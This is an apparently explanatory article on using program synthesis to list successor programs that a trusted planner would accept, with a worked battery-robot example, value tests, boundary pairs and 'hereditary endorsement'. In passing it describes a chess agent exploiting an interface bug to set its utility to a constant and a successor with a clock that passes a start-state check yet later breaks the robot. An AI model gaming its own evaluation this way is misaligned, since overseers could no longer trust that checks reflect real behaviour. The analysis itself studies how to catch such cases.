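# Searching program space for successors a trusted planner would endorse

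## Agents that choose their successors, and programs that search for programs

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent that can write software can write another agent, and an agent with access to its own code can rewrite itself. Either way, it has to choose a successor, the program to which it hands control, which may be a modified version of itself. Program synthesis is a branch of computer science that automates the search for programs that meet a stated requirement. This raises the question of whether an automatic search could list the successors an agent would accept and find the boundary between those and the ones it would reject.

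*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model in which rewriting oneself is equivalent to choosing a successor. In the ordinary model of an agent, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The paper's model differs only in that each action pairs an act in the world with the name of the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that will apply at the next step. The names can be computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. An agent that leaves itself unchanged names its current policy every time, so keeping its own code is also a choice of successor. Some policies are unavailable to the agent because there are always more policies than names.

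The model covers accidental changes to an agent's policy as well as deliberate ones. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy, and so has a robot that patches its code through a terminal. Ordinary learning does not count as a policy change, because a policy in this model takes the whole history of actions and observations as its input. An agent that improves with experience can therefore be following one fixed policy throughout.

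Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, came to a similar view by thinking about agents that are physically part of the world they act on. Such an agent's future self is one more piece of its environment, so they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure your own goals stay the same. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes a related comparison in logic, between an agent that gives a second agent general permission to act and a machine about to modify its source code. The first agent has to vouch in advance for any judgement the second might make, and the machine needs the same assurance about every theorem it will prove after the change. Demski and Garrabrant note, however, that the problem of getting the right goals into a successor is more direct when an agent builds a new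 agent than when it delegates to its own future self.

### Planners, policies and value

A planner is an agent that decides what to do by computing the consequences of its options. In the standard setting the world is always in one of a set of states, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability and yields a reward, which is a number. A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. Value is the expected total reward that a policy earns from a given state, with later reward discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

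V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward for taking the policy's action in state s, P is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the current value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy can achieve from it.

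A planner that knows the optimal values can act well. It can also compute the value of what somebody else's program does and how far that falls short of optimal, which is more useful for choosing successors. Everitt and colleagues used the same notion of discounted value (they use utility where the equation above has reward), but let everything depend on the full history. This covers more kinds of world, but without the short table of states that makes exact calculation easy.

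Their main result is that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function meets two conditions. When the agent evaluates a change to itself, it must predict the future assuming that the new policy will be acting, and it must score that future by its current utility function. They give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. If the agent submits a certain string in place of a move, its utility function becomes the constant 1. Every future is then perfect by the new function, but submitting the string has no such value by the original one, because it wins no games.

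The trusted planner is the agent that decides whether to accept a candidate successor. In the simplest case, it computes optimal behaviour exactly and scores every candidate by the planner's own reward.

### Approving one's own kind

Some agents would accept a successor that works the way they do, and some would not. A satisficer approves any plan whose expected utility exceeds a fixed threshold and otherwise does nothing. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 60 is offered two replacement designs: another satisficer, which it expects to earn 65, and a maximizer, which always picks the best available plan and which it expects to earn 90. It may approve either, because both exceed the threshold. If it approves the maximizer, the maximizer will have no reason to switch back to a satisficer, because 65 is less than 90.

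An agent is reflectively consistent if it would accept a successor of its own kind. The satisficer qualifies. Reflective stability is a stronger property, and it applies to traits. A trait is reflectively stable if an agent that has it accepts only successors that also have it. Satisficing is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would also accept a maximizer as its successor. The standard example of a reflectively stable trait is the goal of an agent that wants only paperclips. Under ordinary circumstances, the agent approves only changes to its code that keep it working for paperclips, because it expects any other change to result in fewer of them. Some agents are not even reflectively consistent. On the usual analysis, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, would choose a successor that follows a different theory.

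With a complete list of the successors an agent accepts, we could check for both consistency and stability. Consistency requires that at least one successor on the list be of the agent's own kind, and stability requires that all of them have the trait. Researchers use "tiling" to mean that a trait persists through a chain of successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

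### Trust without prediction

The paperclip agent can approve a successor without knowing everything the successor will do, and usually it has to. The Vingean principle requires an agent to be able to trust a successor whose individual actions it cannot predict. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent that is less smart has to reason about its successor abstractly.

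People often rely on agents without predicting their exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers chose to run it without knowing which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could justify believing that it was trying to win. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone driving to a new city, who plans the route in advance and leaves the individual steps to their future self. Formal versions of this principle limit the reasons an agent may use when choosing a successor. The agent may rely on a statement about whatever action the successor takes, such as that the successor will have checked it for safety, but not on a forecast that the successor will take one particular action.

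An exact planner violates this restriction because it accepts a candidate by working out what the candidate does in every state. Fallenstein and Soares consider this a flaw in the whole framework of expected utility maximization. Demski and Garrabrant trace it to the assumption in classical Bayesian decision theory that an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which optimal policy its future self will follow. Agents that rely on formal proofs come closer to abstract trust, but they run into the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent proof system cannot prove that its own proofs are always right.

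The exact planner is still a sensible starting point because its verdicts are definite and anyone can recompute them. But it can evaluate only candidates less capable than itself, so a clear separation between accepted and rejected programs is weak evidence about trust in a successor smarter than the planner evaluating it.

### The three parts of program synthesis

A synthesis problem needs a grammar, a specification and a search with a checker. The grammar fixes which programs are allowed. Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints*, give a small one for arithmetic on whole numbers, with these rules:

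```
Int  := x | 1 | -Int | Int + Int | Int × Int
        | if Bool then Int else Int
Bool := Int == Int
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. Every program starts as the symbol Int. Applying rules until no Int or Bool is left produces a finished program, such as x + 1. The program space is the set of programs that a grammar allows, usually up to a size limit.

The specification describes what the program should do, in this example using three input-output pairs: 2 should give 5, 4 should give 17, and 6 should give 37. A person can guess x² + 1, but the synthesizer has to find it by search, and the number of possible programs grows fast with the number of nested levels in their structure. The grammar yields 2 programs of one level, 12 of up to two, 878 of up to three, and more than 112 million of up to four. Four of the 878 satisfy the specification. Two are x × x + 1 and 1 + x × x,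 and the other two write the 1 as 1 × 1. All four have the same behaviour, meaning that they do the same thing in every situation, even though their text differs.

Search methods differ in how they move through the space. A top-down search starts from the bare symbol and fills in the gaps one rule at a time, so it handles partial programs such as (x + Int) + Int, which has two gaps left. A bottom-up search builds small complete programs and combines them into larger ones. *Herb.jl* (2025), a paper on a software library for synthesis, describes stochastic search as starting from a sampled program and repeatedly removing and resampling parts of it. Any of these methods can use a heuristic, a function that scores candidates so that the search tries promising ones early or drops poor ones.

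The checker decides whether a candidate meets the specification. If the specification is a set of input-output pairs, the checker only has to run the program, which takes little compute. But many unintended programs can also pass, such as one that returns x² + 1 for 2, 4 and 6 and zero for every other number. A logical formula can cover all inputs. In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues stated a common form of the problem in which the user supplies such a formula and a restriction on the program's syntax. Checking then requires a verification tool, software that can establish whether a program satisfies the formula. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), these methods often work by trying one implementation after another and learning from each failure. Counterexample-guided versions try candidates in order of increasing size, so they tend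 to find the simplest program that works.

### The planner's approval as the specification

In this scheme, the specification could be the trusted planner's approval rather than a formula or a list of examples. The grammar would then generate candidate successors, the search would propose them, and the planner would check each one using an endorsement test, the rule by which it accepts or rejects a candidate. The programs in the space that pass this test form the accepted set.

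Most synthesizers stop at the first program that works, but studying successors requires more than one, because a single accepted program gives little indication of why the planner accepted it. Near misses are more informative. Suppose the planner accepts a program that sends a delivery robot to the charger when its battery is down to 2 units, but rejects the same program with 1 in place of 2, because the robot would then sometimes strand itself. These programs form a boundary pair, meaning that they differ by one small edit and the planner accepts only one of them. The pair isolates the feature that changed the planner's decision, and a collection of such pairs would trace the boundary between accepted and rejected programs.

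A brief search of the web and the research literature found no published study that runs this whole procedure, but several separate lines of work contain parts of it. Agent foundations, the theoretical field that includes *Embedded Agency* and the tiling results, has an account of what it means to endorse a successor, and syntax-guided synthesis has the search methods. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures*, by Cui, Wang and colleagues, uses reward to guide the synthesis of robot control programs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* addresses who approves a change, proposing that a self-modifying system should have to attach a proof to each modification.

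Other researchers have built agents that do rewrite themselves. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own code to get better at programming tasks and keeps a growing archive of the variants. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), each exploratory child agent starts from the same parent and makes one focused change, and its instructions include acceptance conditions. The parent and child are close to what a boundary pair needs, although one "focused change" to a coding agent may affect several components, while an edit to a small grammar can change a single symbol.

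The nearest match is *SEVerA* (2026), a system for the verified synthesis of self-evolving agents. A large language model proposes components, and the system checks that they are well formed. The model then proposes a whole program that may use them, and a verifier checks that the program has correct syntax, is sure to finish, and meets a behavioural specification. The loop runs until it finds a verified program or exhausts its budget. *SEVerA* calls the language model the planner, but the model only proposes programs, and the verifier judges them. A search for successors that a trusted planner would endorse needs the planner to judge programs instead of proposing them, and it also needs to keep the programs that narrowly fail.

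## How a planner's test divides successors into accepted and rejected

A planner can accept a candidate successor if the successor's value is close enough to the optimum. Which programs it accepts depends on whether it checks this only in the state where the successor would take over or in every state the world could be in.

### The value test

Let V\*(s) be the optimal value of state s, and Vᵖ(s) the value of running program p from s onwards. The shortfall of p in s is V\*(s) − Vᵖ(s), which can never be negative. The tolerance, ε, is the largest shortfall the planner will accept. The endorsement test then has two versions:

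```
Start-state test:  accept p if V*(s₀) − Vᵖ(s₀) ≤ ε
Every-state test:  accept p if V*(s) − Vᵖ(s) ≤ ε for every state s
```

Here s₀ is the state in which the successor takes over. A program that passes the every-state test also passes the start-state test, because s₀ is one of the states. Both tests depend only on behaviour, so two programs that behave the same get the same verdict even if their text differs.

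The planner needs to compute both Vᵖ and V\*. It finds Vᵖ by putting the candidate's actions into the value equation and solving the resulting linear equations, one per state. It can find V\* by policy iteration, which starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to a better action in each state where those values imply there is one, and repeats until nothing improves.

A planner could instead use a fixed threshold, such as accepting any successor that earns at least 5. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the standard form of this problem as deciding whether any policy reaches a given value from the start state. If none does, a planner with that threshold rejects every successor. Accepting successors within a set margin of the optimal value avoids this if the program space contains an optimal policy.

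Researchers have studied both versions of the test under other names. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a start-state test in which the tester does not know the transition probabilities but can repeatedly pick any state and action and observe what happens next. The aim is to decide whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold, using as few samples as possible while keeping the probability of error within a fixed limit. The threshold can be the value of a policy already in use, such as a recommendation algorithm that a company has run for years. The company knows roughly what that algorithm earns and wants to know whether a new one would earn more.

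A planner that is uncertain about the world cannot assume that a successor that passes its test in two possible worlds would also pass in every world between them. Ariu and colleagues give an example with three states in which a policy is worth about 0.87 in one possible world and 0.13 in another, both above a threshold of 0. In a third world, whose transition probabilities are the average of the other two, the same policy is worth about −0.15 and fails.

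The every-state test resembles a definition from software testing. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better than the one under test. A policy passes the every-state test with zero tolerance exactly when it has no bugs. Earlier testing methods looked for runs that end in failure, but some failures are unavoidable, and Steinmetz and colleagues did not want to blame a policy for those. The every-state test also avoids this, because it measures how far a program falls short of the optimum. If a robot has permanently broken down, every program has a value of zero, so the optimum is also zero and no program falls short.

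### A robot with a battery

The following example is small enough to check by hand. A robot has a battery with a charge b of 0, 1 or 2 units, and it starts at 2. At each step it can work or charge:

- Work pays 1 and lowers b by one. At b = 0, however, it pays nothing and breaks the robot for good.
- Charge pays 0 and raises b by one, up to a maximum of 2.

The discount factor is 0.9. Three letters describe a behaviour, giving its action at battery levels b = 0, 1 and 2 in that order. For example, CWW charges when the battery is empty and works otherwise. There are two possible actions at each of the three levels, so there are eight behaviours.

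Policy iteration finds the best policy quickly. Suppose the planner starts from WWW, under which the robot works until it breaks. The values at b = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1.9. Charging at b = 0 would give 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is better than 0, and charging at b = 1 would give 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is better than 1. Working is still best at b = 2, so the improved policy is CCW, with values 4.263, 4.737 and 5.263. With these values, working at b = 1 gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.263 = 4.837, which is better than the 4.737 from charging. The planner therefore switches to CWW, which no further change improves.

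The values of CWW come from three equations:

```
V(0) = 0.9 · V(1)
V(1) = 1 + 0.9 · V(0)
V(2) = 1 + 0.9 · V(1)
```

Substituting the first into the second gives V(1) = 1 + 0.81 · V(1), so V(1) = 1 / 0.19 = 5.263. It follows that V(0) = 4.737 and V(2) = 5.737. Repeating this for the other behaviours, with a tolerance of 0.55, gives the following table:

| Behaviour | Value at b = 0 | Value at b = 1 | Value at b = 2 | Shortfall at start | Largest shortfall | Start-state test | Every-state test |
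|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWW | 4.737 | 5.263 | 5.737 | 0 | 0 | accept | accept |
| CCW | 4.263 | 4.737 | 5.263 | 0.474 | 0.526 | accept | accept |
| WCW | 0 | 4.737 | 5.263 | 0.474 | 4.737 | accept | reject |
| WWW | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.837 | 4.737 | reject | reject |
| CWC | 4.737 | 5.263 | 0 | 5.737 | 5.737 | reject | reject |
| WWC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.737 | 5.737 | reject | reject |
| CCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.737 | 5.737 | reject | reject |
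| WCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.737 | 5.737 | reject | reject |

The last four behaviours make the robot charge when its battery is full. It starts with a full battery, so it sits at the charger forever and earns nothing.

CCW comes close to the optimum. Starting from a full battery, CWW earns rewards at steps 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, while CCW earns them at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the first reward, each of CCW's rewards comes one step later, which lowers CCW's return by 0.474. WCW earns exactly the same as CCW from a full battery, because the two differ only in what they do when the battery is at 0, and neither lets it get that low.

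Any tolerance from 0.53 to 3.8 gives the same accepted sets as 0.55. With a tolerance of 0.5, the start-state test still accepts three behaviours, but the every-state test accepts only CWW, because CCW falls 0.526 short at b = 1. Charging once at b = 1 and then behaving optimally loses only 0.1, but CCW repeats the mistake every second step, so its losses add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.526.

CCW also shows why a mistake can be hard to locate. At b = 2 it takes the optimal action, but its value there is still below the optimum because of what it does one step later. Steinmetz and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a state can be a bug even though the policy's action there is fine. They considered counting only states where the action itself is wrong, but found that a policy could then have no bugs and still be bad. In their example, two zero-cost actions lead back and forth between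 two states. Each belongs to some optimal policy, but a policy that chooses both never reaches its goal. Discounting rules out this problem, because a reward that never comes adds nothing to the value.

A planner can sometimes reach a verdict without knowing the optimum. To reject WWW, it only needs to find CCW, which earns 3.363 more from the start. WWW therefore falls short of the optimum by at least that much, which is far above the tolerance. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that, when a tester has only upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, finding a better policy is the only way to confirm a bug. An upper bound can still help to accept a program. If no policy can earn more than U, and a candidate earns at least U − ε, then its shortfall is within the tolerance. The obvious upper bound for the robot is 10, for a reward of 1 at every step, which is too loose to accept even CWW. A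 tighter bound would have to account for the time spent charging.

### Boundary pairs

For the robot, the natural small edit for forming boundary pairs is to change the action at one battery level. Each of the eight behaviours has three neighbours, which makes 12 pairs in total. Five cross the line under the start-state test and four under the every-state test:

| Action changed at | Pairs that cross under the start-state test | Pairs that cross under the every-state test |
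|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | CWW / WWW | CWW / WWW, CCW / WCW |
| b = 1 | WCW / WWW | none |
| b = 2 | CWW / CWC, CCW / CCC, WCW / WCC | CWW / CWC, CCW / CCC |

In each pair, the planner accepts the behaviour on the left. Under the rule in the right-hand column, a successor must charge at battery level b = 0, must work at b = 2, and may do either at b = 1. The requirement at each level is independent of the others.

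The start-state test does not reduce to a separate rule for each level. Working at b = 0 ruins CWW but does not harm CCW, which never reaches that level. Working at b = 1 is the optimal action, but changing WCW to work there causes it to be rejected, because it then reaches b = 0 and takes the fatal action. The accepted behaviours are those that work at b = 2 and charge on at least one of the other two levels. A person who saw only WCW and WWW might wrongly conclude that the planner requires its successors to charge at b = 1.

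The boundary pairs also depend on what counts as one edit. The program "if b = 0 then charge, else work" behaves as CWW. Replacing the 0 with a 1 gives WCW, which differs from CWW in two actions. The two programs are a boundary pair under the every-state test, but their behaviours do not appear together in the table. So a search over program text can find boundary pairs that a search over behaviours would miss, and vice versa.

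Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, use a related distance. They count how many times one policy departs from another along a run, and take the largest count over all possible runs. If a policy is unsafe in some state, but another policy that departs from it at most once would be safe, changing a single decision repairs it. In their experiments, a search that allowed only one departure often found a safe policy very quickly. But their distance differs from the number of changed actions. CWW and CCW differ at one battery level, but a robot that follows CWW keeps returning to that level forever, so the distance between them is infinite. Jain and colleagues also considered counting differences over the whole policy, which is closer to a boundary pair, but found in preliminary experiments that this took a lot of computation.

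### States the successor is not expected to reach

The two tests disagree only about WCW. Whether the planner should accept it depends on how much the planner trusts its own model. In the model, a robot that follows WCW from a full battery never reaches b = 0, so what it would do there has no effect on reward.

A small error in the model can change the result of the start-state test. Suppose that charging at b = 1 fails once in 250 times and drains the battery to 0. CWW never charges at b = 1, so its value is still 5.737. WCW eventually breaks the robot, so its value from the start falls to 5.175 and its shortfall rises to 0.562, enough for the start-state test to reject it. CCW recovers from the accident by charging again and still passes both tests. The every-state test accepts CCW and rejects WCW even if the model leaves out the accident, so it doesn't require an estimate of the accident's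 probability. But it also rejects programs for mistakes in states they may never reach.

The formal results about self-modification are closer to the start-state test. Everitt and colleagues note that their guarantee of harmless self-modification holds only for the histories the agent experiences, so a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise, as WCW does.

Their result assumes a perfectly optimal agent, which corresponds to a tolerance of zero. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens with a positive tolerance. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has an expected value within ε of the best available. If the agent meets this condition only at the start, its expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

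```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1 / (1 − γ) )
```

Because of discounting, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so a fixed tolerance at the start permits a loss that grows exponentially with t. The second term is the most any agent could lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In the robot example, a successor with a clock can pass the start-state test and still break the robot later. Suppose the program follows CWW for 22 steps, at which point the battery is empty, and then works and breaks the robot. Its loss from the start is 0.9²² × 4.737 = 0.466, which is less than the loss from running CCW, so it passes the start-state test. At the moment it breaks the robot, the loss is 4.737, which is everything the robot could still have earned. The every-state test rejects this program, but only if the planner treats the clock reading as part of the state. For any program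 with a memory, the test has to cover every combination of world state and memory contents.

Tětek and colleagues call this harmless if the agent really cares less about the distant future. It becomes serious if the designers introduced the discount factor for convenience, for example because long-term planning was too hard to compute. They also stress that their result is a worst case and not every such agent will deteriorate.

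Other imperfections do not grow in this way. An agent that always chooses the action it judges best, but misjudges each reward by up to e, loses at most 2e / (1 − γ), even if it can modify itself. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is 20e. A successor that plans perfectly and misjudges each reward by no more than 0.0275 therefore passes the every-state test with a tolerance of 0.55.

### Why an optimal planner gains nothing by handing over

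The tolerance lets the planner accept CCW, even though it can already follow CWW, which earns more. If planning uses no resources, the planner has no reason to accept CCW. No policy has a higher value than the optimum in any state, so an optimal planner cannot gain by handing over control and may lose.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this for agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, each choice pairs an action with the policy that will act next, and the optimal agent, π\*, picks the pair with the highest value. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states three assumptions under which π\* never modifies itself: the environment can affect the agent only through its observations and actions, the agent has enough computing power to calculate the values exactly, and it changes its policy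 only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history, π\* switches to a different policy π′. Since it switches only for a strict gain, there is an action a′ after which π′ has a higher expected value than π\* does.
2. This expected value is an average over the observations that might follow a′. If the average is higher for π′, then there is at least one observation after which π′ is strictly better than π\*.
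3. In that situation, both policies receive the same immediate utility, and the same discount applies to what follows. The difference must come from the next pair of action and policy, so π′ must choose a better pair than π\* does.
4. But π\* by definition chooses the best pair in every situation, which is a contradiction.

Without the assumption about strict improvement, the optimal agent might switch to a different policy of equal value. Hibbard defends the assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no benefit. Everitt and colleagues later removed it. They let the agent break ties arbitrarily and showed that every policy it could switch to still acts optimally in the situations that arise. They also mention a good reason to switch: the new version might do the same thing with less computation.

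That reason has no place in a model where computation is free. Suppose instead that the planner pays a cost c at every step for working out what to do, and that the successor is a simple program that costs nothing to run. The planner's own value from state s is then V\*(s) − c / (1 − γ), since a cost of c at every step forever adds up to c / (1 − γ). Handing over to p is worth Vᵖ(s). The planner does at least as well by handing over if

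```
V*(s) − Vᵖ(s) ≤ c / (1 − γ)
```

This is the value test, with the tolerance equal to the total discounted penalty for planning. A tolerance of 0.55 means a penalty of 0.055 per step. With that penalty, a planner that keeps control of the robot earns 5.737 − 0.55 = 5.187, so it would do better to hand over to CWW, CCW or WCW. If running the successor also carries a penalty, the tolerance is only the difference between the two.

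The accepted set contains the programs the planner would rather run than continue planning, so it can include programs worse than CWW. The planner would choose CWW over the other two if CWW were available and took as little compute to run. A tolerance is of little use to a planner that has already found the optimal policy and can store it as a short table. It is useful when the optimal policy is too large to store or too slow to run.

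Hibbard's book discusses a further difficulty for planners with limited computing power. His proposition assumes that the agent can calculate every value exactly, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with the length of the history. An agent that approximates the values would benefit from more computing power, but it cannot work out how much, because it would have to simulate what it would compute with the extra power while the world kept changing. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn a model of itself. It would record how much value followed its past actions and use this record to predict the value of new ones, including upgrades to its own hardware.

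### The best program a machine can run

Another way to account for limited computation is to change the standard of comparison. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes between an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations, and an agent program, which runs on a particular machine. Every program running on a machine produces some agent function, but many agent functions can't be produced by any program on that machine. The paper calls those that can be produced feasible. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must give the right output at the right time, not just eventually.

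A perfectly rational agent has the highest expected value over all agent functions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected value over all programs its machine can run. The trusted planner's V\* is the perfectly rational agent's value, and there may be no successor that can reach it.

Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess to show the difference between perfect play and bounded optimality. A program could in principle search every line of play to the end and choose the best move in each position, but it would lose on time long before it finished. No program on an ordinary computer can play perfectly under a time limit. However, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, 2 to the power of about 67 million. At least one of these has the best expected result against a given group of opponents, and any such program is bounded-optimal.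 Russell and Subramanian could not yet identify one.

They could identify the best program for simpler machines that choose from a fixed set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If each second of running time reduces the value of a decision by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. If there is a fixed deadline, it is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, the highest-quality procedure may not be the best. In one of their examples, one procedure has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, another has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds. The slower procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value on its own is 0.21. The faster one finishes in time with probability 0.5,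 so its expected value is 0.25.

Suppose the robot's successor program has to run on a cheap controller with no memory and a sensor that reports only whether the battery is full. The controller cannot distinguish b = 0 from b = 1 and must take the same action at both, so it can run CCW, WWW, CCC and WWC, but not CWW. The best of these is CCW, which is bounded-optimal for this controller, but its value from the start is 0.474 below the optimum. A planner with a tolerance of 0.4 would reject CCW and every other program the controller can run.

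The planner could avoid this by measuring the shortfall from the best program the machine can run. CCW would then have no shortfall, but a poor machine would lower the standard. Without a sensor, the controller could run only WWW and CCC. WWW would be bounded-optimal, so a planner using this relative standard would accept it, even though it breaks the robot after three steps. Measuring from V\* at least shows that the machine is inadequate.

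Hibbard describes a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment computes the agent, so it limits the agent's time and memory and can replace the agent's program. The designer chooses only the initial program, subject to a maximum length. Hibbard admires how little the framework assumes, but notes that it gives no way to calculate the probabilities it needs.

### Hereditary endorsement

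The value test evaluates what a program does while it is in control. A successor that can build or become another program may also hand over control, and a well-behaved program may be willing to hand it to a bad one. The planner's value calculation includes such a handover if the planner knows it will happen. The calculation does not include a handover that the successor would accept but is not expected to make, just as the start-state test does not include what WCW would do at b = 0.

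Hereditary endorsement closes this gap. A program has this property if it behaves acceptably, and so does every successor it would accept, every successor those would accept, and so on. The behaviour test at each step can be the value test or something stricter, such as requiring a proof. The term is not established, but the construction is familiar in computer science as a greatest fixed point.

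Let A(p) be the set of successors that program p would accept. A set of programs X is closed under succession if X contains all of A(p) for every p in X. The hereditarily endorsed programs form the largest set that is closed under succession and contains only programs that behave acceptably. This largest set always exists because the union of all sets that meet these two conditions also meets them.

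The word "largest" is necessary because the empty set and many small sets are also closed under succession. Building the set from the bottom up, by endorsing a program only once all of its successors have been endorsed, would exclude every reflectively consistent agent. Such an agent would accept a copy of itself, so it would have to be endorsed before it could be endorsed. Starting with all the programs and removing the bad ones avoids this circularity.

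The procedure is therefore one of pruning. The planner first removes every program that misbehaves. It then removes every program that would accept one of those already removed, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Consider four programs:

| Program | Behaves acceptably | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | P1, P2 |
| P2 | yes | P2 |
| P3 | yes | P3, P4 |
| P4 | no | (does not matter) |

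The planner removes P4 because it misbehaves. On the first pass, it removes P3 because P3 would accept P4. On the second pass, it removes nothing, because P1 and P2 accept only each other or themselves, so the procedure stops. P1 and P2 are hereditarily endorsed, but P3 is not, even though it behaves as well as they do. With a finite number of programs, the procedure always ends, because every pass except the last removes at least one program. Each removal can be explained by a chain of acceptances that ends in a program that misbehaves. For P3, the chain is P3 → P4.

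The rule requires all of a program's accepted successors to be good, not just one, because the successor makes the choice rather than the planner. Jain and colleagues treat uncertain outcomes the same way. In their framework, a policy is safe in a state only if no possible outcome of its actions, however unlikely, ever leads to an unsafe state.

The planner requires every program in the chain to be within 0.55 of V\* in every state, so the last program has to meet the same standard as the first. If each program instead accepted successors that fell up to 0.55 short of its own value, the losses could add up to 5.5 after ten handovers, which is almost everything the robot could earn.

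Hereditary endorsement is sensitive to small changes in what programs accept. Suppose an edit to P2 makes it accept P3 as well and changes nothing else. The first pass still removes P3, because P3 accepts P4. The second pass now removes P2, because P2 accepts P3, and the third removes P1, because P1 accepts P2, which leaves no programs. The two versions of P2 form a boundary pair even though they act identically while in control. P1 also loses its endorsement, although the edit doesn't change P1.

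## Enumerating candidate successors by size

The planner can apply the endorsement test to any candidate successor, but it still needs a supply of candidates. The most direct method is to generate every program the grammar allows, starting with the smallest, and test each in turn. This is practical only because most of the programs behave exactly like a smaller one, and the search can detect and discard these duplicates without asking the planner to test them.

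### Building large programs from small ones

Suppose that a successor for the battery robot must come from this grammar:

```
P := W | C
   | if b<1 then P else P
   | if b<2 then P else P
```

W means work, C means charge, and b is the battery level. The size of a program is the number of actions and ifs it contains. There are two programs of size 1, W and C. A program of size 3 has one of two conditions and one of two actions in each branch, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At size 5, one branch has size 1 and the other has size 3, in either order, so there are 2 × (2 × 8 + 8 × 2) = 64. At size 7 there are 2 × (2 × 64 + 8 × 8 + 64 × 2) = 640. The total up to size 7 is 714.

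Between them, these programs have only the robot's eight behaviours. Bottom-up enumeration takes advantage of this. It keeps a bank of programs with different behaviours and builds new programs only from those in the bank:

1. The search puts W and C in the bank. Their behaviours are WWW and CCC.
2. It builds the eight programs of size 3. Four of them have new behaviours (CWW, WCC, CCW and WWC) and go into the bank. The other four, such as "if b<1 then W else W", behave like W or C, so the search discards them.
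3. It builds the programs of size 5 whose branches are both in the bank. There are 2 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 32 of these, half the full number. Two have new behaviours, WCW and CWC.
4. The bank now covers all eight behaviours, so the search stops.

The search has built 42 programs instead of 714, and the planner has to test only eight. In most problems nobody knows in advance how many behaviours there are, but the search can still stop once every program built from two members of the bank repeats a behaviour already in it, because any larger program would then repeat one too.

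Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output on every input that the search checks. For the robot, the search can check all three battery levels. Synthesizers that work from examples usually check only the example inputs, and keeping one program for each behaviour greatly reduces the number they have to consider. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) considers arithmetic expressions built from x, 0, 1, addition and multiplication. There are several thousand such expressions up to three levels deep, but they have only a few dozen different behaviours.

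For each of the robot's behaviours, the next table gives a smallest program and how many of the 714 programs produce that behaviour. The verdicts are for a tolerance of 0.55.

| Behaviour | Smallest program | Size | Programs up to size 7 | Start-state test | Every-state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWW | if b<1 then C else W | 3 | 89 | accept | accept |
| CCW | if b<2 then C else W | 3 | 89 | accept | accept |
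| WCW | if b<1 then W else (if b<2 then C else W) | 5 | 30 | accept | reject |
| WWW | W | 1 | 149 | reject | reject |
| CWC | if b<1 then C else (if b<2 then W else C) | 5 | 30 | reject | reject |
| WWC | if b<2 then W else C | 3 | 89 | reject | reject |
| CCC | C | 1 | 149 | reject | reject |
| WCC | if b<1 then W else C | 3 | 89 | reject | reject |

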